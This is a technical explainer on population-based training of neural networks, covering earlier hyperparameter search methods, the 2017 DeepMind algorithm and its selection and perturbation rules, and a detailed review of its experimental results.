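# Population-based training and its use in searching for agent configurations and adversarial strategies

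## How neural networks were tuned before 2017

Population-based training (PBT) trains several neural networks in parallel. At intervals, the weak models copy the weights and settings of strong ones, change the copied settings slightly, and continue training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) because networks are sensitive to settings that somebody has to choose, and the known ways of choosing them took either many machines or a lot of time. Other researchers have since applied the idea, or parts of it, to groups of game-playing agents, to the prompts and programs around language models, and to red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an AI system fails.

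### Weights, losses and hyperparameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when the network assigns low probability to the right labels. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. A training run is the whole series of steps from the random weights to the finished network, and long runs take weeks or months.

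A hyperparameter is a setting that controls a training run and that gradient descent does not learn. The usual example is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Steps that are too large make the weights overshoot good values, and with steps that are too small, the run ends before the network has learned much. Even a modest network has several hyperparameters. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, tuned nine for an image classifier with only three layers: the number of passes through the data, the learning rate, four penalties on large weights, and three numbers that govern how the network rescales its internal signals.

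Write $\theta$ for the weights and $h$ for the hyperparameters. One step of training is then $\theta \leftarrow \text{step}(\theta \mid h)$, and tuning is a second search wrapped around the first:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \; L_{\text{valid}}(\theta_h)$$

Here $\theta_h$ stands for the weights at the end of a run with setting $h$, and $L_{\text{valid}}$ is the loss on a validation set, which consists of examples not used in gradient descent. The outer search takes a lot of compute because each evaluation of the function requires a whole training run. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) describe the approach nearly everyone took, which was to choose a set of trial settings, train with each, and keep the best. The methods differed in how they chose the trials.

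### Many machines or many weeks

Suppose an engineer has 20 candidate settings to test, and each run takes one week on one machine. She can rent 20 machines and finish in a week. With one machine she might wait up to 20 weeks, but each result can guide her next choice, so she may well stop after eight runs. With five machines, she could test all 20 settings in four rounds, which would take four weeks. Testing all 20 uses 20 machine-weeks however many machines she rents.

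Grid search is the simplest parallel method. The engineer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so the number of runs is the product of the lengths of the lists. With five values each, two hyperparameters need 25 runs and six need 15,625. Snoek and colleagues repeated a published grid search on a small problem, a topic model (a statistical model that sorts documents by theme) with three hyperparameters and 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 combinations. Each run took five to ten hours, so the grid took roughly 60 to 120 processor-days.

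Random search draws each trial at random from the same ranges that a grid would cover. Bergstra and Bengio showed why this can work better than a grid. If only one of two hyperparameters affects the result, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it in nine trials, whereas nine random trials test nine. They found that only a few hyperparameters mattered much on most of their data sets, but these differed from one data set to the next, so nobody could know in advance which ones to search most finely. They also compared random search with experts who had combined grids and hand tuning on networks with 32 hyperparameters. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets, better on one and worse on two.

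Sequential methods use the results of earlier runs. In the oldest of them, hand tuning, a person looks at how the last run went and changes the settings. According to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, people traditionally tuned by hand because they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible. However, a manual search is hard for other researchers to reproduce.

Bayesian optimisation automates the same loop. After each run, a program fits a statistical model (typically a Gaussian process) to all the results so far. For any untried setting $h$ the model gives a predicted loss $\mu(h)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(h)$. The program then picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best loss yet seen, $f_{\text{best}}$:

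$$EI(h) = \sigma(h)\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)\big], \qquad \gamma = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. A setting can score well because the model predicts a low loss there or because the model is very unsure about it, so the search alternates between refining good regions and looking into unknown ones.

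On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Snoek and colleagues reported a test error of 14.98% with this method, against 18% for a human expert's settings. Their best learning rate was a hundred times smaller than the expert's. The size of the gain is in some doubt because Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, obtained the winning settings from Snoek and colleagues but could not reproduce the 14.98%. Their own best model with the same architecture reached 17.0%.

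Bayesian optimisation can use several machines at once. Snoek and colleagues did this by averaging over the possible outcomes of unfinished runs when choosing the next one. But some runs must still finish before others can use their results. Jaderberg and colleagues object that when one run takes weeks, even a few rounds take too long.

### Stopping bad runs early

Much of the 20 machine-weeks goes to runs that look hopeless by the second day. Successive halving stops such runs early. It gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one remains. In a rough version, the engineer would run all 20 settings for a day, the best ten for a second day, five for a third and two for a fourth, then let the last one finish the week. That would take 40 machine-days instead of 140.

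Successive halving can discard a setting that starts slowly but would have ended well. With a fixed total budget, the engineer has to choose between many candidates with short trials and few candidates with long ones, and she cannot know beforehand which is better for her problem. Hyperband, introduced by Li and colleagues, runs several versions of successive halving, each with a different number of candidates and length of trial. In their worked example, each version keeps a third of its candidates at every cut. The version with the most candidates trains 81 settings for 1 pass through the data each, then trains 27 of them to 3 passes, 9 to 9, 3 to 27 and 1 to the full 81. This takes 405 passes even if every survivor restarts from scratch, while training all 81 settings in full would take 6,561. The version with the fewest candidates trains 5 settings to the end without cutting any.

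On three image data sets Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. It did not win everywhere. On photographs of house numbers Bayesian methods kept up with it, and a Bayesian method that also stopped bad runs early beat it. In its basic form Hyperband draws its candidates at random and, as *DEHB* (2021) points out, does not learn from the settings it has already tried, which can leave it behind in longer searches. Jaderberg and colleagues had a different complaint, about the first day: to finish within the time of one training run, Hyperband needs a very large number of machines at the start. (Neither family of methods has gone away. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) still covers both.)

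### When one setting is wrong for the whole run

Every method so far, in its usual form, returns one setting and keeps it throughout training. This is not necessary, since the step at time $t$ can have its own hyperparameters $h_t$, and a run then follows a schedule $(h_1, \dots, h_T)$. Practitioners have long lowered the learning rate during training, taking large steps early to make progress quickly and small ones later to converge. But there are usually too many schedules to search. If the engineer can choose among her 20 settings each day for a week, she has $20^7$, or 1.28 billion, possible schedules. So people either held the setting constant or wrote down a simple rule in advance.

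The case against a constant setting is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the consequences of its actions. The program, or agent, observes the state of an environment (the screen of a video game, say) and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number such as points scored. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. One complete attempt, such as a single game, is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. A hyperparameter called the discount factor often makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy's weights to raise the expected return.

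A network that learns to label photographs trains on a fixed set of images, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting. An agent that cannot get out of the first room of a game collects experience only from that room. Once it finds the door, the data change, and the learning rate that suited the first room may not suit the rest of the game. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan et al., 2022) treats this dependence of the data on the current policy as one of the differences between tuning in reinforcement learning and tuning elsewhere.

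For years, the claim that the best hyperparameters change during training rested more on argument than on measurement. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) measured the change in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*. They trained three common algorithms on simulated control tasks: DQN on balancing a pole, SAC on hopping with one leg, and PPO on walking with two. They divided each training period into three or four phases. At the start of each phase, they took the best policy so far, continued training it under 128 different settings with five random seeds each, and mapped which settings scored well. The maps changed strongly from phase to phase. PPO had a single good region, which moved. For SAC, the good range of discount factors stayed about the same, while late in training more and more learning rates came close to the best score.

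So the best setting moves during training, at least in these three cases, though how far seems to depend on the algorithm or the task. Each algorithm had its own task, so the experiment cannot separate the two. Knowing the best settings at each stage also does not establish how much return an agent gains by following them. Mohan and colleagues chose each phase's winner by training every candidate to the end, because early scores in reinforcement learning are a poor guide to final ones. They suspect that early-stopping methods, which judge a run by its early learning curve, are not the best choice in reinforcement learning.

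Copying good settings from a similar problem does not avoid the difficulty either. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the best settings can vary dramatically from one video game to the next, although researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then use the same settings for the full set.

### Evolutionary search, with and without inherited weights

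PBT also descends from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and give each a score, called its fitness. Selection removes weak candidates and lets strong ones reproduce. Mutation makes small random changes to the offspring, and the cycle repeats. These algorithms need only a score, not a gradient, so they can search over things that gradient descent cannot easily handle, such as the number of layers in a network or the learning rate.

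When the candidates are neural networks, each one must be trained before it can be scored, and the designer must decide whether its offspring start from fresh weights or from a copy of the parent's trained weights. Copying the trained weights is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on characteristics they acquire in life.

Castillo, Arenas and colleagues, in *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, compared the two choices on small networks, with populations of 200. In the Lamarckian version, they saved trained weights back into the population. In the other, training counted towards fitness but its results were not passed on. This second version uses the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn steers evolution. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* argues that the effect is purely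 Darwinian, although it looks Lamarckian. On a task of identifying types of glass, the Lamarckian version found its best network after 52 generations on average, with an error rate of 32%, while the other took 119 generations and reached 31%. Generation counts varied widely between runs, and the one-point difference in error is within the noise. In the Lamarckian runs, a good network appeared early, its descendants took over the population, and progress stopped. Castillo and colleagues conclude that inheriting weights is faster but more likely to end in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

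Learning speed matters more for larger networks. If each candidate gets only a few passes through the data before it is evaluated, networks that learn fast beat networks that would end up better with more training. Inheriting weights reduces this bias because training accumulates over generations. *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) tested this with four passes per candidate. The version that inherited weights needed less data and reached higher accuracy than the version that reset them after each mutation.

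*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017), published in March 2017, some months before PBT, was its closest forerunner. It evolved a population of 1,000 networks at Google. A worker process picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, copied the other, applied one of eleven mutations to the copy, trained it for 25,600 steps and returned it to the population. Most mutations altered the architecture, such as by adding a layer, but one changed only the learning rate and another simply let training continue. Because a copy could inherit its parent's weights, a series of these two mutations amounted to one long training run with a learning-rate schedule. Starting from single-layer networks, the method produced a network with 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.7% for the best hand-designed network in the paper's comparison. The schedules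 were a by-product of a search for architectures, whereas PBT keeps the architecture fixed and searches for the schedule.

### Three uses of the word "population"

In the work that followed, "population" came to stand for three rather different things:

- learners that copy one another, each with its own weights and hyperparameters, as in PBT itself;
- opponents that a learner trains against, which supply variety and need not share any weights;
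- an archive of candidate prompts or programs, which a search edits and scores, usually while the weights of the language model stay as they are.

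## The 2017 algorithm, step by step

Suppose the engineer rents 20 machines for a week and starts each with a different random setting. With random search, she would train all 20 networks for the full week and keep the best one. With PBT, she compares the networks every evening. Each of the four machines with the worst networks replaces its network and settings with copies from one of the best four, changes the copied settings slightly and continues training. She still pays for 20 machine-weeks and finishes in a week, but the settings dropped on Monday evening use no machine time on Tuesday.

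Jaderberg and colleagues call the method a hybrid of random search and hand tuning. They also say it adds no computational overhead, which is roughly right compared with a random search of the same size. Someone who already knew good settings could train one network with a twentieth of the compute that a population of 20 uses.

### The problem

PBT looks for a schedule $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_T)$ instead of a single setting. Starting from initial weights $\theta_0$, the steps form a chain:

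$$\theta_T(\mathbf{h}) = \text{step}(\dots \text{step}(\text{step}(\theta_0 \mid h_1) \mid h_2) \dots \mid h_T)$$

and the best schedule is the one whose final weights score highest:

$$\mathbf{h}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{h}} \; Q(\theta_T(\mathbf{h}))$$

Here $Q$ is the metric that people care about, such as validation accuracy or an agent's average return. Gradient descent works on a separate training objective, $\hat{Q}$, which has to change smoothly with the weights so that a program can calculate its gradient. A translation network, for instance, learns by raising the probability it gives to each word of a human translation, but researchers judge the result by BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words the output shares with a human translation. BLEU jumps when a word changes and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. PBT needs only the value of $Q$, so it can select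 for BLEU directly while gradient descent optimizes the word probabilities.

Jaderberg and colleagues note that $\hat{Q}$ and $Q$ should be correlated. Otherwise training changes the weights in ways that don't improve $Q$, and selection can only pick out improvements that happened by chance. $\hat{Q}$ can depend on the hyperparameters, many of which are coefficients on terms in the training objective, but $Q$ must be the same for every member so that their scores can be compared.

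### The loop

Each of the $N$ members has its own weights $\theta$, hyperparameters $h$, latest fitness $p$ and step count $t$. All members run the same loop in parallel:

```
repeat until training ends:
    theta = step(theta, h)           # gradient descent on Q-hat
    p = eval(theta)                  # fitness: measure Q
    if ready(p, t, population):
        new_theta, new_h = exploit(theta, h, p, population)
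        if new_theta differs from theta:      # a copy took place
            theta = new_theta
            h = explore(new_h)
            p = eval(theta)
    publish (theta, h, p, t + 1) to the population

at the end: return the theta with the highest p
```

The explore line runs only after a copy. A member that is doing well keeps its settings and continues training, so new settings appear only in members that have just copied another member. Because the copy includes the weights, training with a new setting starts from a partly trained network, one of the best in the population, rather than from random weights.

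PBT avoids searching all $20^7$ possible schedules in the engineer's week by extending 20 of them a day at a time and abandoning the ones that are behind. It therefore loses any schedule that looks poor on Wednesday but would have been the best on Sunday. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) argues that this greedy selection can leave the final network worse than a good hand-tuned schedule would.

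The ready test makes sure that enough gradient descent has happened since the last change for the new settings to show an effect. In practice it is a fixed number of steps. These are the values that Jaderberg and colleagues used:

| | Reinforcement learning | Translation | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 to 80 | 32 | 45 |
| Fitness | mean reward of the last 10 episodes | BLEU on a validation set | a variant of the Inception score |
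| Steps between chances to copy | 1 to 10 million agent steps | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Copying rule | t-test or truncation | t-test | truncation or binary tournament |
| Perturbation factors | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.5 or 2 |

The Inception score rates generated images using a trained image classifier's predictions. Jaderberg and colleagues used a smaller classifier for selection than for their main results, because selecting on the reported score might have fitted the networks to that score. The translation runs lasted 400,000 steps and the image runs 1,000,000, and in both cases each member had about 200 chances to copy another member.

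### Who copies whom

Fitness in reinforcement learning is noisy, since an agent can have a few lucky games. The t-test rule is the most careful about this. Member $i$ picks another member $j$ at random, and compares their last ten episode rewards with Welch's t-test, which allows the two to have different spreads:

$$t = \frac{m_j - m_i}{\sqrt{s_j^2/10 + s_i^2/10}}$$

where $m$ is the mean reward and $s$ the standard deviation. Member $i$ copies $j$ only if $m_j$ is higher and the difference passes the test. Say both agents have a standard deviation of 20 points. If $i$ averages 50 and $j$ averages 60, then $t$ is about 1.1, well below the 2.1 that a conventional 5% test requires, and nothing happens. If $j$ averages 75, $t$ is about 2.8 and $i$ copies.

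Truncation selection ranks the whole population. A member in the bottom 20% copies a member chosen at random from the top 20%, while the middle 60% continue training without copying. Binary tournament selection is simpler. It compares a member with one other chosen at random, and the first copies the second if the second has a higher score, even by a small margin.

Truncation and tournament selection spread the best member at a similar rate. Suppose all 45 members of a population apply the rule at once. Under truncation, nine members copy from the top nine, so the best member gains one new copy on average. In a tournament, each of the other 44 members has a 1 in 44 chance of picking the best member, which also gives one new copy on average. But a tournament replaces about half the population per round, including many average members that happened to meet a slightly better one, while truncation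 replaces a fifth.

Truncation replaces the bottom fifth of the population even when the differences between members are pure noise. Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's robot simulator, describes a different cut-off. Leaders must score above the population mean, and underperformers below it, by both a set number of standard deviations and a set absolute amount. When all the scores are close together, no member is far enough from the mean to copy another or be copied.

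### How the copied settings change

There are two explore rules. *Perturb* multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen independently at random. *Resample* has some probability of replacing each hyperparameter with a new draw from the distribution used for the starting values. For agents in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game levels, starting learning rates were drawn from between 0.00001 and 0.005 on a logarithmic scale, so a value near 0.0001 was as likely as one near 0.001.

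Multiplying makes sense for settings like these because the starting value may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Raising a setting tenfold takes 13 multiplications by 1.2, and lowering it tenfold takes 11 by 0.8, which is feasible with 200 chances. With factors of 2 and 0.5, either change takes four. Using 1.2 and 0.8 also creates a slight downward bias, since one increase and one decrease together leave 96% of the original value. Selection can easily outweigh this bias if the setting matters, but a setting that doesn't matter will tend to shrink over a long run.

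Some settings are choices from a list and cannot be multiplied. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) moved ordered settings to the next value up or down and drew unordered ones at random. (This is Ang Li of DeepMind, not Lisha Li of Hyperband.) The current defaults in Ray, an open-source library for running programs on many machines, combine both explore rules by giving each setting a 25% chance of a fresh draw and otherwise multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2. Ray also copies from the top quarter to the bottom quarter instead of using fifths. Repeated multiplication can carry a setting outside its starting range, as Ray's *A Guide to Population Based Training with Tune* warns, so anyone with a hard limit needs to enforce it separately.

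*Population Based Training*, from the documentation of Sherpa, another tuning library, includes a very small example of the full algorithm. Five networks learn to recognise handwritten digits. Only the learning rate is searched, and a network can copy another after each pass through the data. After the first pass, the best network had an accuracy of 96.2% with a learning rate of 0.0034, and the worst had 92.0% with 0.00025. The worst network then loaded the best one's weights and multiplied the copied learning rate by 1.2 to get 0.0041. After the second pass, its accuracy was 96.9%, slightly ahead of the network it had copied.

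The winner after five passes reached 97.3%. Its lineage, the chain of copies and changes leading back to an initial member, used a learning rate of 0.0034 for three passes and 0.0027 for the last two, which is the schedule PBT found. However, another network that kept a rate of 0.0010 throughout reached 97.2%, so this single run is no evidence that the schedule helped.

One can train a new network from scratch using the schedule from such a lineage. Ray has a replay tool for this, but according to its documentation the result will not be exactly the same, because the tool repeats the changes to settings but does not load other members' weights.

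### Two workers and a hidden target

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a problem small enough to do by hand. There are two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the metric is

$$Q = 1.2 - (a^2 + b^2)$$

which is highest, at 1.2, when both are zero. The training program does not know this formula. It can follow the gradient of a substitute,

$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_a a^2 + h_b b^2)$$

and can measure $Q$ at any point. There are two workers, both starting at $(0.9, 0.9)$, where $Q$ is $-0.42$. Worker A has $h = (1, 0)$, so its gradient steps reduce only $a$. Worker B has $h = (0, 1)$ and reduces only $b$. Whoever knew the formula would of course choose $(1, 1)$.

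On its own, neither worker can exceed 0.39, however long it trains. Worker A can reduce $a$ to zero, but $b$ stays at 0.9, so it reaches at most $1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$. Worker B has the same limit because it can reduce only $b$.

Now suppose one worker copies the other every four steps. The arithmetic below rests on two assumptions that are not in the paper. First, each step multiplies the active weight by 0.8, as gradient descent does here with a learning rate of 0.1. Second, a worker copies only the other's weights and keeps its own direction.

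| | Worker A (reduces $a$) | $Q$ | Worker B (reduces $b$) | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 |
| After 4 steps | (0.37, 0.90) | 0.25 | (0.90, 0.37) | 0.25 |
| B copies A | (0.37, 0.90) | 0.25 | (0.37, 0.90) | 0.25 |
| After 8 steps | (0.15, 0.90) | 0.37 | (0.37, 0.37) | 0.93 |
| A copies B | (0.37, 0.37) | 0.93 | (0.37, 0.37) | 0.93 |
| After 12 steps | (0.15, 0.37) | 1.04 | (0.37, 0.15) | 1.04 |

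The workers tie after four steps, so it makes no difference which of them copies the other. When worker B copies worker A, its score stays at 0.25, but $a is now small and the remaining error is in $b$, the weight B can reduce. After four more steps, B is at about $(0.37, 0.37)$ with a $Q$ of about 0.93, while A, still on its own path, has a $Q$ of 0.37.

The second assumption matters because in the full algorithm a member also copies the hyperparameters. If worker B had copied both the weights and the direction of worker A unchanged, the two workers would be identical and both would head towards 0.39. Multiplying the copied direction, $(1, 0)$, by 0.8 or 1.2 would still leave them heading there, because its second component would stay zero.

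Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization* describes a rerun in which this happened. It used a slightly different metric, $1.2 - (0.75a^2 + b^2)$, so the workers no longer tied. With fixed settings, they stalled at 0.39 and 0.59. With PBT, set to run an exchange every four steps and give each setting a 50% chance of being redrawn, both were above 1.199 after 100 steps.

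At the first exchange in that run, the worker that reduced $a$ was behind and copied the other. The program multiplied the copied $h_a$ of 0 by 1.2, which left it at 0. At the second exchange, the same worker copied again, but this time the program happened to draw a new $h_a$ of 0.92. Four steps later, that worker led by 0.68 to 0.53, and the other worker copied it.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested copying and perturbation separately on their version of the toy problem. Copying alone gave most of the gain, and perturbing the direction added only a little. This is consistent with a setup in which the copier keeps its own direction. The toy problem favors copying because $Q$ has no noise and progress on $a$ never undoes progress on $b$, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

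### Running it without a controller

A random search already runs many training jobs side by side. Jaderberg and colleagues turn it into PBT by adding only a place that every job can read and write, such as a shared folder. Each member periodically saves a checkpoint, a file with its weights and settings, and records its fitness alongside. When a member is ready, it reads the fitness of the others and applies the exploit rule to itself. If the rule calls for copying, it loads the other member's checkpoint, and that member does not have to stop or respond. No central program coordinates the members, and fast machines never wait for slow ones. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) used a decentralised version of this kind to train simulated robot arms with multi-fingered hands.

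The drawback is that the algorithm compares members at different stages of training. A member that reports early may rank among the leaders because the others have not reported yet, and so keep settings that it would have replaced had it reported a few minutes later. A member on a slow machine may have good settings but score badly only because it has taken fewer steps.

A synchronous version, in which all members stop at the same step to compare results, avoids this but makes them all wait for the slowest. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest a compromise for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Each member runs a fixed number of steps at its own speed, and the members exchange results once all or most of them have finished. They also allow members to run partly one after another, which takes longer but should keep PBT's advantage over random search per unit of compute.

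Two years later Li and colleagues, who included Jaderberg and Dalibard, went back to a central controller, mainly because more urgent jobs on a shared cluster can push a worker off its machine, which the shared-folder design handles badly. They also wanted people to be able to use PBT without rewriting their training programs. So they cut training into short trials. A worker requests a job from the controller, receives a checkpoint and a set of hyperparameters, trains for, say, 1,000 steps, reports its score and requests another job. It needs no information about the rest of the population.

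When a trial finishes, the controller compares it with one random opponent, and the better of the two becomes the parent of the next trial. The opponent must come from the same generation or a recent earlier one, so that fast machines don't have an unfair advantage. On a speech-synthesis network, this limit worked better than allowing opponents from any generation or only from the same one.

The controller also allows a population to have more members than there are machines. In the speech experiment each worker occupied 18 graphics processors, so training 20 members at once would have needed 360. Li and colleagues instead used five workers, which trained the members in turn. Reaching a given generation with 20 members then took about three times as long as with five. Each trial also has to restart the training program, and this start-up was the largest source of overhead. With this design,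 shorter trials allow more frequent exchanges but leave the processors idle for more of the time.

### Which settings PBT can search

PBT can search any setting, such as the learning rate, that the training program can change mid-run while still using the copied weights. Jaderberg and colleagues also searched dropout rates, which set how much of a network the training program randomly switches off at each step to prevent overfitting. For game-playing agents, they searched the entropy cost, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, and the unroll length, which sets how many moves back the gradient calculation reaches. None of these settings affects the size or shape of the network, so the copied weights still fit. PBT can't tune a setting that acts only at the start of training, such as the spread of the initial random weights, because changing it later has no effect.

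Even a change to the learning rate can be lost when a member loads a copied checkpoint. Programs usually save the state of the optimiser (the part that carries out gradient descent) with the weights, and that state includes the old learning rate. Loading the checkpoint then silently replaces the rate chosen in the explore step with that of the copied member. Ray's example code therefore sets the new rate again after loading.

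The basic algorithm cannot tune the number of layers. A member that copies the weights of a six-layer network and then changes the setting to seven has no weights for the seventh layer. Sherpa recommends Bayesian optimisation for such settings. Li and colleagues partly solved the problem with a loader that restores only the checkpoint variables whose names match those in the new network, leaving the rest of the network untrained. A larger network may therefore score worse than its parent at first and lose the next comparison before its new parts have learned anything. Later versions of PBT that search over architectures need a way to handle this.

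## What the 2017 experiments showed

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on three sets of games, a translation task and an image-generation task. In each test, they also trained a second population of the same size for the same number of steps, but its members did not copy one another. The table gives the score of the best member of each population.

| Problem | Members | Settings PBT changed | Baseline | PBT |
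|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | learning rate, entropy cost, unroll length | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | learning rate, entropy cost, intrinsic reward cost | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | learning rate | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | learning rate, three dropout rates | BLEU 22.30 | 22.65 |
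| Image generation | 45 | two learning rates | Inception score 6.45 | 6.89 |

PBT beat the baseline on all five tasks, by between 2% (translation) and 23% (Atari). The game and translation baselines were random searches over the same settings, while the image baseline used a learning-rate schedule tuned beforehand. The networks are small and weak by current standards, so the gap between the last two columns matters more now than the scores themselves.

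### Mazes, Pac-Man and StarCraft

The DeepMind Lab agent was UNREAL, which learns from extra practice tasks as well as from its game score. Its gain of 13 points is an average, and the levels differ a lot:

| Level | Random search | PBT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nav_maze_all_random_02` | 62.0 | 92.4 | +49% |
| `nav_maze_random_goal_01` | 114.2 | 149.4 | +31% |
| `lt_horse_shoe_color` | 75.4 | 90.2 | +20% |
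| `stairway_to_melon_01` | 189.7 | 192.4 | +1% |
| `nav_maze_static_03` | 588.9 | 594.8 | +1% |
| `emstm_non_match` | 66.0 | 66.0 | 0% |
| `seekavoid_arena_01` | 42.5 | 42.3 | 0% |
| `emstm_watermaze` | 39.0 | 36.7 | −6% |

These are probably raw game scores, since their plain averages over all 15 levels, 135 and 150, do not match the percentages in the first table. On six of the 15 levels, PBT raised the score by less than 2% or not at all. Scores rose most on the six mazes with a random element, by between 19% and 49%.

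The DeepMind Lab maze `nav_maze_random_goal_01` requires the agent to remember where a goal is. PBT gradually lengthened the unroll there, so gradients were calculated over more past steps and the agent could learn to use its memory. In a December 2017 talk, Jaderberg and colleagues pointed out that the unroll length on DeepMind Lab had moved outside its initial range of 5 to 50 steps. The random search could only draw values from that range, so part of PBT's lead may come from having a wider range, which a random search could also have been given.

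"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" also attributes part of PBT's success to luck. A few agents happen to explore well early on, and PBT copies their weights to other members of the population. In a random search, no other agent benefits.

The Atari experiments used Feudal Networks, an agent in which one part of the network sets goals and another earns an "intrinsic" reward for pursuing them. The researchers picked four games on which this design was already known to do well. PBT raised the best Ms Pacman score from 6,506 to 9,001, a record at the time for an agent that saw only the pixels, but it raised the score on the racing game Enduro by just 6%.

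The StarCraft II results are the weakest of the three. In a mini-game about gathering minerals and gas, random search scored 3,345.8 and PBT 3,345.3. PBT more than doubled the score for building marines, but only from 0.17 to 0.37. The clearest gain was in one of the combat games, where the score rose from 94.6 to 124.7.

### Translation

The translation network was a small Transformer, trained with a sixteenth of the usual amount of text per step. In the main text, Jaderberg and colleagues say their baseline came from a huge amount of hand tuning and Bayesian optimisation. In the appendix, however, the original settings scored only 21.23 after the same number of steps, and the baseline of 22.30 seems to come from a random search over the learning rate and dropout rates. It is unclear whether anyone had carefully tuned the original settings for such small batches, so I would not take the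 result as evidence that PBT tunes better than an expert.

PBT rediscovered something like the experts' schedule. The learning rate began very low, rose a thousandfold and then decayed roughly exponentially. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, fell back to where it started and slowly climbed again. People would be unlikely to design this dropout schedule in advance, but a single lineage cannot show whether it helped, because dropout could also have drifted this way if it had little effect on performance.

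PBT compared the population's members on one set of sentences, and the reported BLEU scores come from a separate test set. PBT's lead was 0.52 BLEU on the set used for selection and 0.35 on the test set.

### Two Inception scores

The image experiment used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. PBT tuned each network's learning rate separately. It lowered both rates over time, but it lowered the discriminator's much more steeply.

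Neither network's training objective measures how good the images look, so Jaderberg and colleagues selected members by a version of the Inception score:

$$IS = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\; D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a generated image, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probabilities a trained classifier gives the possible labels for that image, and $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over all the images. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. The score is high when the classifier gives one label a high probability for each image and that label varies from image to image. With a thousand possible labels, the score can range from 1 to 1,000.

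A search that selects on such a score may find images that score higher without looking any better. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) made small changes to a generator's images that raised their score to 900 without making them look more natural. Real photographs from CIFAR-10 score about 10. They warn that choosing between models by Inception score also tends to favor images that score higher without looking better.

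The smaller classifier that Jaderberg and colleagues used for selection was a precaution against this. It was trained on CIFAR-10, while the classifier behind the reported score was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand labels:

| | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR score, used for selection | 6.38 | 6.80 |
| ImageNet score of the network with the best CIFAR score | 6.45 | 6.89 |
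| Highest ImageNet score of any member at any time | 6.48 | 7.02 |

Picking the winner by the reported score would have increased PBT's lead from 0.44 to 0.54 without any change in the networks. Using a different score to pick the winner is only a partial precaution, because both scores use the same formula. A generator that repeated one sharp picture of each kind of object would do well on both.

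The ± figures usually reported with Inception scores do not help much in judging the gain. As Barratt and Sharma explain, these figures come from splitting one network's images into ten batches, so they do not measure the variation between training runs.

Jaderberg and colleagues tuned the baseline for this experiment thoroughly, trying two shapes of learning rate decay at three lengths with 45 workers each. This took 1.4 million steps per worker, compared with one million in the PBT run. The best schedule lasted only 200,000 steps, so they continued the baseline for another 800,000 at a hundredth of its starting learning rate to match PBT's million. A schedule designed for the full million steps might have done better, though PBT's own scores also flattened in the second half of its run.

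### How many members PBT needs

The Atari experiments repeated the comparison at four population sizes, with three runs per condition. Each table cell gives the random-search score, then the PBT score.

| Game | 10 members | 20 members | 40 members | 80 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,742 / 1,511 | 1,645 / 2,454 | 1,947 / 2,752 | 2,055 / 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 3,970 / 4,110 | 3,884 / 4,202 | 4,018 / 4,481 | 4,279 / 5,386 |
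| Ms Pacman | 5,635 / 5,509 | 5,280 / 5,714 | 6,177 / 8,124 | 6,506 / 9,001 |
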